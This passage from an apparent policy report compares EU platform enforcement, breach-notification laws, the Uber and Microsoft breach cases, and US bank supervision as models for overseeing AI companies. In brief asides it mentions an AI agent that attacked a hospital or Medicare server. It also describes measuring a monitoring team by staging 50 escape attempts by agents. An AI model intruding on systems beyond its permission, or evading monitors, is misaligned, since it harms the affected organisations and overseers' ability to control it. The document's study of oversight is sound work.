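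Other cases have been much slower. The Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, in December 2025. It found that X's paid blue check mark misled users about who was verified, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The fine did not concern hate speech, and the part of the investigation covering illegal content continued. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok about its advertising archive and did not fine it. In early 2026 the Commission opened a new case over sexualised images produced by X's chatbot Grok, and made a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law.

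Most of these decisions concern product design and access to information. Officials can check whether an advertising archive works without judging anyone's opinions, so such cases are easier to prove than a general failure to control hate speech. They also attract less suspicion of censorship, though they have not avoided it entirely. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the DSA, and four campaigners from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans.

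American states have obtained design changes from Meta by suing it. More than 40 attorneys general alleged that Facebook and Instagram encouraged compulsive use by young people, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion and change parts of its platforms, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Law360's *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* puts the sum at $17.1 billion and adds that the deal mandates many of the safeguards found in state child-safety laws, most of which are under challenge. The settlement came almost three years after the main group of states sued in October 2023, but the states can enforce it, which they could not do with a promise to a minister.

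### How far the comparison carries to AI agents

A demand that OpenAI isolate its hacking tests from the internet does not suppress anyone's opinions. Under Vullo, an attorney general may threaten to enforce a real security or consumer-protection law if the aim is not to punish speech. Bambauer's reasoning also makes such pressure easier to defend, because a legislature could openly pass the same requirement without violating the First Amendment. His worry about accountability still applies, because victims and rival companies do not learn what a company has agreed to fix when it reaches a private understanding with a ministry.

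Some demands on AI companies do involve speech. Threatening to cancel a company's contract because an official disliked its chatbot's answers about politics, or because its chief executive had criticised the government, would be much closer to Vullo's alleged conduct. Binding rules can also raise speech concerns. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report that an agent entered a hospital's server on a certain date should be easier to defend, because it requires facts, not the company's views on a contested subject.

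Outsiders can also test social media companies more easily than AI companies. A charity in Vienna could report a post to Facebook and check the next day whether it was still there, but it cannot do anything similar with OpenAI's test environment. Even monitoring as limited as the Commission's in 2016 would therefore require an AI company to grant access, voluntarily or because a law compelled it.

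AI companies also have figures that sound impressive but are hard to interpret, such as those Jason Kwon gave the Australian committee. A regulator might publish the share of known incidents that a company reported within 72 hours. A company that reported promptly could score 100 per cent even if it noticed only a few incidents and took a long time to notice them.

A more useful measure would start from a known number of failures. An evaluator with access could stage 50 escape attempts in a company's test environment, without telling the monitoring team when, and count how many the team caught and stopped. The evaluator would also have to count how often the team stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong, since a team that halted every agent would stop all 50 attempts.

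## Breach reporting in cybersecurity

California's breach-notification law, the first in the US, has required companies since July 2003 to tell Californians when hackers obtain their personal data. Every US state had a similar law by 2018, and regulators of financial markets and critical infrastructure have since added their own reporting requirements. Researchers have had time to measure the effects of the older laws, but nobody can yet measure the effects of reporting rules for AI incidents.

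### Who hears about a breach, and when

State laws require a company to notify people when an intruder obtains their unencrypted personal data, such as a name together with a driver's licence or Social Security number, so that they can watch their bank accounts or freeze their credit. Many states also require the company to notify the attorney general. Some states set a deadline, commonly 30 to 60 days, and others require only notice without unreasonable delay.

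In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, adopted a rule to benefit investors. It requires a listed company to publish a notice within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. That decision can come well after the company discovers the incident, but the company must not delay it unreasonably. The notice can leave out technical details that would hamper the company's response.

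Under the EU's NIS2 directive, organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport must send national cybersecurity authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The directive covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption or loss, so an organisation can't wait to see whether the damage occurs before reporting. In return, the authority should reply within 24 hours where possible and, if the organisation asks, give advice on containing the incident.

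The American counterpart is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022. Companies that run critical infrastructure will have to tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule and held town halls in June 2026 to gather more comments (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

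| Duty | Who receives the report | Deadline | What it must say about the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| State notification laws | Affected people, often also the attorney general | Up to about 60 days, or without unreasonable delay | Little or nothing in most states |
| SEC rule | Investors and the public | 4 business days after deciding that the incident is material | Nothing technical |
| NIS2 | National cybersecurity authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Likely root cause and the measures taken |
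| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Updates until the company says it has fully resolved the incident |

### Whether notification reduced harm

The best-known evidence comes from *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), which estimated that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 per cent on average. States adopted their laws in different years, so the study compared identity theft in states that had a law with that in states that did not yet have one, using consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009.

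Breaches caused at most 35 per cent of the identity thefts whose cause was known. If that share held for all identity theft, a 6 per cent reduction in thefts caused by breaches would reduce identity theft overall by about 2 per cent. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* gives the same 2 per cent figure for an earlier draft of the study, which used data up to 2007.

The study has several limits. Many victims never complain to the FTC, and a notification letter may prompt some of them to do so, which would make a law look less effective than it was. Few victims know how a thief got their details. A law in one state can also help people in others, which blurs the comparison between states. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint first notified about 35,000 Californians, as their state's law required, and wrote to roughly 110,000 people elsewhere only after attorneys general in other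 states protested. Those attorneys general had no notification law to enforce, but the notices required by California's law had given them the facts they needed to apply pressure.

The 6 per cent estimate also does not show why identity theft fell. People who received letters may have protected themselves, or companies may have improved their security to avoid having to send any. Schneier describes the second effect as forcing companies to deal with the true costs of their breaches. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says the laws are supposed to work mainly through companies' wish to protect their reputation and sales, and concludes that whether the laws do work is "far from settled".

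Researchers who looked directly for better security have found little. The economist Raviv Murciano-Goroff studied the web-server software that American organisations were running and found only a small improvement after the laws passed. The laws generally exempt encrypted data, which gives hospitals good reason to buy encryption software. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that hospitals which installed it did not have fewer publicised data losses overall, and had more losses through fraud or missing equipment. This may be because staff took less care once they believed the data was safe.

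Some state laws make companies notify regulators or credit agencies, some let victims sue, and some excuse a company that judges harm to be unlikely. Because of these differences, an average over all the states could hide a few effective laws among many weak ones. A study described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* uses identity-theft reports since 2000 to separate the effective laws from the ineffective ones.

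### Uber paid to hide its breach

In 2014 a hacker found a login key for Uber's cloud storage in code that was publicly visible on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The hacker used the key to download data on tens of thousands of drivers. The FTC began investigating Uber's security, and in 2015 the company hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its security chief. He gave a presentation to the FTC's staff and testified about how Uber encrypted its data.

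In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same kind of key in the code there, and again used it to download data. The breach affected 57 million people, and the hackers took the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 of them, a combination that state notification laws typically cover. Public exposure and a federal investigation had not been enough to stop Uber from leaving keys in its code, which had caused the first breach.

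According to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Sullivan and a group of colleagues then tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that the stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not.

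No regulator discovered the concealment. Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in the autumn of 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public, more than a year after it happened.

The law had more effect once the facts were known. The FTC replaced a settlement it had already agreed with Uber with a stricter one, requiring the company to report certain future incidents and submit all its outside privacy audits. In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states. A jury convicted Joe Sullivan, a former Uber cybersecurity executive, in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and concealing a felony, and a judge gave him three years' probation (*Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (Dissent, 2025)). The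 appeals court upheld the conviction, rejecting the argument that the agreement with the hackers had made their access lawful after the fact. Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, according to its docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026).

Neither conviction was based on the notification laws. Prosecutors could charge Sullivan with obstruction because the FTC already had an investigation open. A security chief who hid a breach when nobody was investigating would be harder to prosecute, though the company could still face penalties under state law. An AI company could similarly relabel an incident, for example by recording an agent's intrusion as authorised testing.

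### Microsoft's stolen key

In May 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They broke into the accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They got in with a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code that let them forge the proof Microsoft's systems use to show that a user has logged in.

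The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated the Microsoft breach. President Biden had created the board by executive order in 2021, loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (Greene, 2025, in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*). The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, but Microsoft cooperated fully. It also questioned rival cloud companies, so it could compare Microsoft's practices with theirs.

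The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the breach was preventable. The intruders used a stolen key from 2016 that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021. After an outage that year, the company stopped replacing such keys by hand, though it had no automatic system ready and no alert for old keys. A separate flaw let the stolen key, which was meant for consumer accounts, open business and government email. Microsoft did not notice the theft, the flaw or the intrusion. The State Department detected the intrusion because it paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert to search them.

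The board also got Microsoft to correct a false account of the cause. In September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post saying the hackers had probably found the key in a file created when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence of the key in any such file, and told the board in November that the post was inaccurate. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked when it would do so. Until then, customers thought Microsoft knew how the hackers had got the key. When the board finished its review, Microsoft had tested 46 hypotheses and still did not know, partly because it had not kept the necessary logs.

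Sixteen of the board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft. Its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report and was acting on all sixteen (Smith, 2024, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). Microsoft has since described the changes in progress reports, including *Securing our future* (2025).

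| What the board found | What Microsoft says it changed |
|---|---|
| It had stopped replacing signing keys and protected them poorly | By September 2024 it stored the keys in dedicated security hardware and replaced them automatically |
| Its products used different software to check login tokens | One standard set of software covered 73% of the tokens issued for its own apps in September 2024, and 90% by April 2025 |
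| It lacked the logs to show how the key was stolen | It set a two-year minimum for keeping security logs, which its teams were still adopting in April 2025 |
| It had charged customers extra for useful logs | It made more logs available at no extra charge and kept them for 180 days by default |
| Its culture gave security too little priority | It tied part of senior leaders' pay to security and made security part of every employee's performance review |

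These changes are specific, and the first two address known causes of the breach. Because Microsoft never found out how the hackers stole the key, it cannot be sure that they couldn't steal one the same way again. It says only that the improvements help against the methods it suspects the hackers used.

### Who checked Microsoft's repairs

The board recommended that CISA ask the major cloud companies every year which of the board's security practices they had adopted, publish the answers, and name any company that refused to give information. Microsoft invited CISA to its headquarters for a technical briefing, which is less independent than such a review because the company decides what to show. CISA is not known to have published an annual review like the one the board recommended.

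The board also could not follow up on its own work, because on 20 January 2025 the Trump administration removed the members of every advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security. The department described this in a memo as an effort to eliminate "the misuse of resources" (The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). At the time, the board was investigating the Salt Typhoon hacks, in which attackers linked to China had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. Katie Moussouris, a former member, said in Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that any new members would probably have to start that investigation from scratch.

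A president had created the board by executive order, so another could dismiss its members without asking Congress. Australia established its Cyber Incident Review Board by statute in 2024 and gave it a limited power to demand documents from organisations that refuse to provide them voluntarily. A statute protects a board better against a change of government, but it cannot guarantee that a government will appoint good members or pay for enough staff.

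Microsoft's progress reports are now the main public evidence on its repairs, but they are hard to interpret because Microsoft wrote the objectives, set the targets and judged its own progress. In April 2025 the company reported that five of its 28 security objectives were nearing completion and 11 had made significant progress. In November it reported five and 12. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. These figures suggest real but slow progress, since the programme began in November 2023.

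Some of the measures also changed between reports. In April 2025 Microsoft said that 92 per cent of "employee productivity accounts" had phishing-resistant logins. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports 99.97 per cent, but of "user/device pairs" rather than accounts. Protection probably improved, but the two percentages do not show by how much.

No repeat of the stolen-key attack is publicly known. In July 2025, hackers broke into many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first patch had failed to fix them completely. That attack involved a different product and a different fault, so it provides little evidence about whether Microsoft's keys are safe. It raises more doubt about whether Microsoft has followed the board's broader recommendation to change its security culture.

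### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024, a month after the board's report came out, CISA launched a voluntary pledge for software companies. Microsoft was among the 68 original signatories, and more than 200 other companies have joined since. Each company promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals:

- getting more users to log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password
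- reducing the use of default passwords
- reducing whole classes of software flaw
- getting more customers to install security patches
- publishing a policy that lets outsiders look for flaws and report them
- recording flaws promptly and accurately in a public catalogue
- making it easier for customers to find evidence of an intrusion

Outsiders can check some of these goals. Anyone can read a company's disclosure policy or look up its entries in the catalogue, and a customer can install the software and see whether it still has a default password or whether useful logs cost extra. But only the company knows what share of its users use multi-factor authentication, or how many customers have installed a patch. Progress on reducing classes of flaw is especially hard to judge, because a fall in the number of published flaws could mean that the code is better or that fewer people were looking.

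CISA does not audit the companies' claims, and a company that makes no progress faces no penalty. The pledge is still better than the White House commitments of 2023 because it has a deadline and calls for measurements. But it depended heavily on a few people, and the two CISA officials most closely associated with it, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left the agency in the spring of 2025.

Some requests, such as better logs for customers, appeared in both the pledge and the board's review. Microsoft had begun to expand its free logging before either, under pressure from CISA and publicity about the State Department's premium licence. The government was also one of its largest customers. Microsoft's signature therefore does not show that the pledge caused the change.

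### What officials may do with a company's report

Uber's lawyers had reason to fear that the FTC would use news of a second breach against the company. Australia has tried to reduce this fear without excusing the breach itself. Under laws passed in late 2024, a company can give details of a cyber incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, or to the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Officials can use the details to help the company, warn other possible victims or brief ministers, but they generally cannot use them, or pass them to a regulator, to penalise the company for breaking a civil law.

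Suppose a hospital tells the directorate that hackers got in through a server the hospital had failed to update for two years. The directorate can warn other hospitals with the same server. It cannot send the hospital's account to the privacy regulator as the basis for a fine, and the account is generally inadmissible against the hospital in court. But the regulator can use its own powers to demand the server's maintenance records, and patients can still sue. The hospital must also make any other reports the law requires.

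Australian officials call the protection "limited use" and not a safe harbour because the company remains liable for what it did. Australia may extend the arrangement to AI developers, but it is too new for anyone to know whether companies have become more candid.

CIRCIA combines a duty to report with a similar limit on how regulators can use the reports. Once it takes effect, regulators will not be able to punish a company solely on the basis of what it reported to CISA. If a company fails to report, CISA can issue a subpoena, and the government can use the information it obtains in an enforcement case. A company therefore has more legal protection if it reports than if it waits for CISA to find out.

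### Whether short deadlines get in the way of repairs

Many companies that commented on the proposed CIRCIA rule wanted a narrower scope, less work and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules. Their complaint about duplication is justified. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) notes that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements at 22 agencies. At a small water company, the engineer who fills in the forms may be the only person who can repair the system. One shared form would save that engineer more time than an extra day or two on each deadline.

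Critics are also partly right that early reports contain little. Many of the first notices under the SEC rule said only that the company had found an intrusion and was investigating. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to file notices under a different heading if they had not determined that the incident was material, so that investors could tell which incidents mattered. Deadlines for public disclosure can also help attackers. In November 2023 a ransomware gang reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack, although the rule was not yet in effect. A confidential report to a cybersecurity agency carries less of this risk.

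A short report can be more useful than a detailed one that is wrong. Microsoft published its blog post more than two months after discovering the stolen key, and its explanation still misled customers. The board recommended that cloud companies say what they do not know as well as what they know, and promptly correct their mistakes. NIS2 fits this advice because the first warning can be a few lines long and the organisation has weeks to establish the cause.

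Early warnings also work only if somebody reads them. The board found that some victims of the Microsoft intrusion ignored the company's notices or mistook them for spam. It proposed an alert that would appear on a victim's phone, like the emergency alerts for missing children. Services Australia similarly overlooked OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach. Once staff found the email, it contained enough detail for them to confirm the flaw. Understanding why the agent had attacked the server would take a much longer report, which no Australian law required OpenAI to write.

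## Private and public supervision of banks

American bank supervisors don't have to wait for a company to report a fault, as cybersecurity agencies mostly do, because the law gives their examiners access to a bank's records and staff even when nothing has gone wrong. They can also take escalating measures to get a fault fixed, from a confidential letter to a government takeover of the bank. Three federal agencies share the work. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, supervises some state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most of the remaining state-chartered banks.

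### From a confidential finding to a public order

Each of the largest banks has a team of examiners that follows it all year. They meet its managers, read its internal risk reports and examine particular subjects in depth. When they find a serious weakness, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written finding that goes only to the bank's managers and directors. The Fed also has a more urgent version, the "matter requiring immediate attention".

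The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for examiners, requires each finding to describe one concern, its root cause, what could happen if the bank does nothing, and what the bank must achieve. Managers then commit to a plan that sets dates and names who is responsible. If examiners cannot identify the cause, they must direct the bank to find it. They normally check progress every quarter until the bank has fixed the problem.

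Banks take an MRA seriously, even though it is not a court order, because examiners can take harsher action and a bank with poor ratings may not be allowed to expand. The table shows the main steps, drawn mostly from this manual and the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026).

| Measure | Public? | What it demands | Who confirms completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | No | Nothing | Nobody; OCC examiners may not track the bank's response |
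| Matter requiring attention | No | Correction of one weakness by an agreed date | Examiners, relying heavily on the bank's internal auditors if those auditors have a satisfactory rating |
| Memorandum of understanding | No | Correction of weaknesses that the bank failed to fix after an MRA | Examiners, in the same way |
| Cease-and-desist order (a "consent order" if the bank agrees to it) | Yes | Specific corrections by set deadlines, sometimes with limits on the bank's business | Examiners, in the same way, plus an outside reviewer if the order requires one |
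| Receivership | Yes | The bank's owners lose control, and the government sells it or winds it up | Not applicable |

A federal court can enforce a cease-and-desist order. Breaching the order can lead to fines, and a wilful breach is grounds for receivership. A memorandum of understanding carries no such penalties, though the agency can follow the memorandum with an order. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance over unsafe practices, according to the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). Losing insurance would close most banks, because few people would keep their savings in an uninsured one.

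The sequence resembles Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, except that outsiders cannot see the lower half. A bank needs permission to reveal a memorandum of understanding. Officials have a good reason for this secrecy. If depositors read that the government doubts a bank, they may all withdraw their money, and a bank with a curable weakness could fail within days. But the secrecy also means outsiders rarely hear about cases where private persuasion worked. The Silicon Valley Bank case is known in detail because the bank failed and the Fed then released its files.

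### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Most of its deposits were above the limit that the FDIC insures, so its customers had reason to withdraw their money as soon as the bank seemed to be in trouble. It had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. On 8 March 2023, after a year of rising rates, it announced that it had sold bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

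The Fed published a review of its own supervision seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers (Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*). Twelve were urgent, and the oldest dated from June 2019. The Fed had issued 54 findings since the start of 2019, so examiners must have accepted 23 repairs as complete.

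Examiners had seen the weaknesses that brought the bank down. They noticed problems with its management of interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but issued no finding about them until November 2022. In November 2021 they issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay customers who want their money back. In May 2022 they issued three urgent findings about its board, risk management and internal auditors. That August they gave the company a deficient rating for governance, which normally leads to a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed nearly seven months later.

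Meanwhile, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk measurements so that the risks looked smaller, but did not fully address them.

### Why supervisors waited

Some of the delay came from the Fed's 2018 decision to raise the threshold for more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which postponed that supervision for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Staff could see the bank approaching the new threshold but worried that senior officials would object if they applied the stricter standards early. When the bank crossed it in February 2021, the Fed had no plan for the handover, and a new team had to learn about the bank from the beginning.

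In the autumn of 2021, the new team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and officials decided they did not yet have enough evidence to reverse that judgment. The new ratings came out in August 2022.

Examiners told the Fed's reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. No written policy required this. In 2021 staff warned the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped the memorandum because they thought senior officials would not support it. A later draft memorandum had to go through several departments and the California regulator, and staff delayed it further while they considered whether upcoming examinations would add to it.

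The Fed also had too few supervisors. Between 2016 and 2022 the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3 per cent. The team supervising the bank had approval for 20 people but only 15 at the end of 2022. Fed staff in Washington, who checked on the examiners, also missed the problem and rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks as "strong" that year.

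In the review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, the Fed put part of the blame on the change of attitude after 2018. That cannot be the whole explanation, because examiners had been slow to act before then. The Fed acknowledges in the same review that its inspector general studied 35 banks that failed between 2009 and 2011 and found that many examiners had identified the key risks but had not acted in time to make the banks deal with them. Private supervision seems prone to this delay even when nobody is pressing examiners to go easy.

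Critics of the Fed argue instead that examiners spread their attention too widely. The list of open findings partly supports this view, since 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems and data and only one concerned interest rates. But a lack of focus does not explain why the six findings on liquidity, which was the right subject, had stayed open for 16 months.

Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) called the Fed's account "selective and incomplete", a fair worry about any agency that investigates itself. The Fed has since begun an outside review at the urging of Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor (the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*). That review has also been questioned. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asks the inspector general whether it wastes government money, and cites a report that the contractor had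 asked for more time.

It is unclear whether faster action would have saved the bank, and the Fed does not claim that it would have. But each month of delay made the bank's problems more expensive to fix. In 2021, before rates rose, the bank could have sold long-term bonds at little or no loss. By the autumn of 2022, any serious fix meant admitting to large losses, and the bank set off the run when it eventually announced such losses.

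### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, because managers set sales targets that many employees could not meet honestly. Private supervision failed there too. The OCC admitted in 2017 that its examiners had known in January 2010 of 700 internal complaints about employees gaming the sales targets and had not pursued the cause. After regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016, it dropped the targets, but other abuses came to light, such as charging borrowers for car insurance they did not need.

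In February 2018 the Fed issued a public cease-and-desist order that stopped Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets, roughly its size at the time (Schroeder and Anand's *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal* (2025)). The bank had to strengthen its board's oversight and its controls over compliance and operations, then have a third party review the results. The Fed also said the bank would replace three directors, according to *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) by ICBA, a trade group for small banks.

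A company pays a fine once and can treat it as a cost of doing business. The asset cap, by contrast, cost Wells Fargo more the longer the bank took to fix its problems, and fixing them was the only way to get the cap lifted. The cap was also easy to monitor because the bank publishes its total assets every quarter.

Managers at first expected the cap to last about a year, but it lasted more than seven. The Fed rejected the bank's early plans as inadequate. The chief executive left in March 2019, and his successor, Charles Scharf, who arrived that October, replaced most of the senior managers. The chair of the board and another director resigned in March 2020, after a congressional staff report criticised the board for not holding managers to account. The bank also had to build controls that covered all of its businesses, because an investigation for its independent directors had traced the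 scandal partly to a decentralised structure in which the leaders of each business largely policed themselves. In December 2022, while the cap was still in place, the federal consumer-finance regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and accounts.

The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after reviewing the bank's work and the third party's assessments and then making its own assessment of governance and risk management (the Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025)). The order's other provisions stayed in force. Barr credited "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision", as quoted in RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). He was hardly a neutral judge, because he had been in charge of that supervision for more than two years. But the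 third party and the Fed had both checked the repair, and no company in the 2026 AI cases has yet had its repairs checked by two sets of outsiders.

There is no official figure for what the cap cost Wells Fargo. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, its assets stayed just under $2 trillion while Bank of America's grew from about $2.3 trillion to $3.3 trillion. At the same rate, Wells Fargo would have reached about $2.8 trillion. The difference is a rough measure of the business it gave up, not of its lost profit, and the scandal might have slowed its growth even without the cap. The cap also limited what the bank could do for customers. Wells Fargo turned away deposits from large companies to stay under the limit, and in April 2020 the Fed had to loosen the cap so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

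The two cases differ too much for a fair comparison of private findings and public orders. Wells Fargo was profitable and in no danger of failing, so the Fed could wait seven years for a thorough repair. A cap on growth might have helped Silicon Valley Bank a great deal in 2020, but it would have done nothing by late 2022, when customers were already withdrawing money.

### Attention, formality and publicity

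It is hard to tell whether supervision works because examiners spend more time on troubled banks. Simply comparing banks that receive more and less supervision would make supervision look harmful, just as counting sick patients would make hospitals look harmful.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got round this by using the Fed's 12 districts. Examiners spend more hours on the largest banks in each district, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A bank that ranks near the top in one district might rank much lower in another, so the study could match similar banks that received different amounts of attention. The closely watched banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. In a summary of an earlier version, Hirtle, Kovner and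 Plosser (2016) noted that shareholders did give up some return in exchange for the lower risk.

This is the best evidence that attention itself is useful, but hours are a crude measure of it, because an examiner might spend an hour reading a report or arguing with a chief executive. The comparison also cannot show whether banks became safer because of what examiners told them in private or because they feared a public order.

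*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) examines how publishing enforcement orders affects bank regulators. Before 1989 the agencies generally did not publish these orders. A law passed that year, after a wave of failures among savings and loan institutions, required them to. Afterwards regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on signs of trouble that the public could also see. The orders also became longer and more complex, with more boilerplate. Publicity therefore seems to influence officials as well as banks, since a regulator who is seen to act late has to explain why. It may also make orders less useful to the people who must carry them out.

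Comparing orders before and after 1989 is risky, because the savings and loan crisis would have led to more of them anyway, and the same law strengthened the regulators' powers. Kleymenova and Tomy considered the crisis as a possible explanation. Their most persuasive result is that the change was stronger in counties where more people read newspapers. The law and the crisis affected the whole country, so this pattern points to publicity, though the crisis did not hit every county equally. In their survey of the research, Hirtle and Kovner still conclude that the effect of disclosure is difficult to separate from other changes in supervision.

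The evidence on formal orders is weaker. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, describes work by Delis and colleagues in which banks took less risk after public enforcement actions, but some of those banks would probably have cut back anyway after getting into trouble. Orders can also hurt people who were not at fault. *The real effects of banking supervision* (2018) found that enforcement actions against banks operating in a single local market temporarily reduced personal income growth there, presumably because the banks lent less.

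None of these studies compares banks that received a private finding with similar banks that received a public order for the same fault. That comparison would be the most useful for designing AI oversight, but few researchers outside the agencies could attempt it while the private findings stay secret.

### Operation Choke Point and the case against secrecy

Officials can also use a confidential finding to make a demand they could not defend in public. The usual example is Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department investigation launched in 2013 into banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. The department subpoenaed more than 50 banks and payment companies. Some of the cases were sound. One North Carolina bank paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that it had ignored plain signs of fraud.

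The FDIC published a list of merchants it associated with high risk, which placed lawful businesses such as payday lenders and firearms dealers alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders began to lose their bank accounts and said that examiners had told their banks to drop them. A hint from an examiner may be enough to make a bank drop a payday lender, because one such customer matters little to the bank, just as one post matters little to a platform, and the lender cannot see what the examiner wrote.

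The extent of the pressure is still in dispute. The FDIC's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the Justice Department's operation, but later reported that FDIC officials had pushed banks out of the legal business of lending against expected tax refunds. The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017. When the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders in 2019, it acknowledged that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies.

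Examiners could justify such pressure by pointing to "reputation risk", the danger that the public would think badly of a bank because of its customers. Maria Vullo used the same idea in her letters about the NRA. In April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC barred examiners from criticising a bank on that ground or encouraging it to close accounts because of it (OCC and FDIC, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). The agencies said that reputation risk had not helped to predict bank failures and had made examinations too subjective (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule*, 2026). The Fed had proposed similar limits in February.

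This reform closely fits the complaint because it removes a vague ground for private pressure but leaves examiners free to act on credit losses, fraud or breaches of the law.

### Narrower findings and quicker closure

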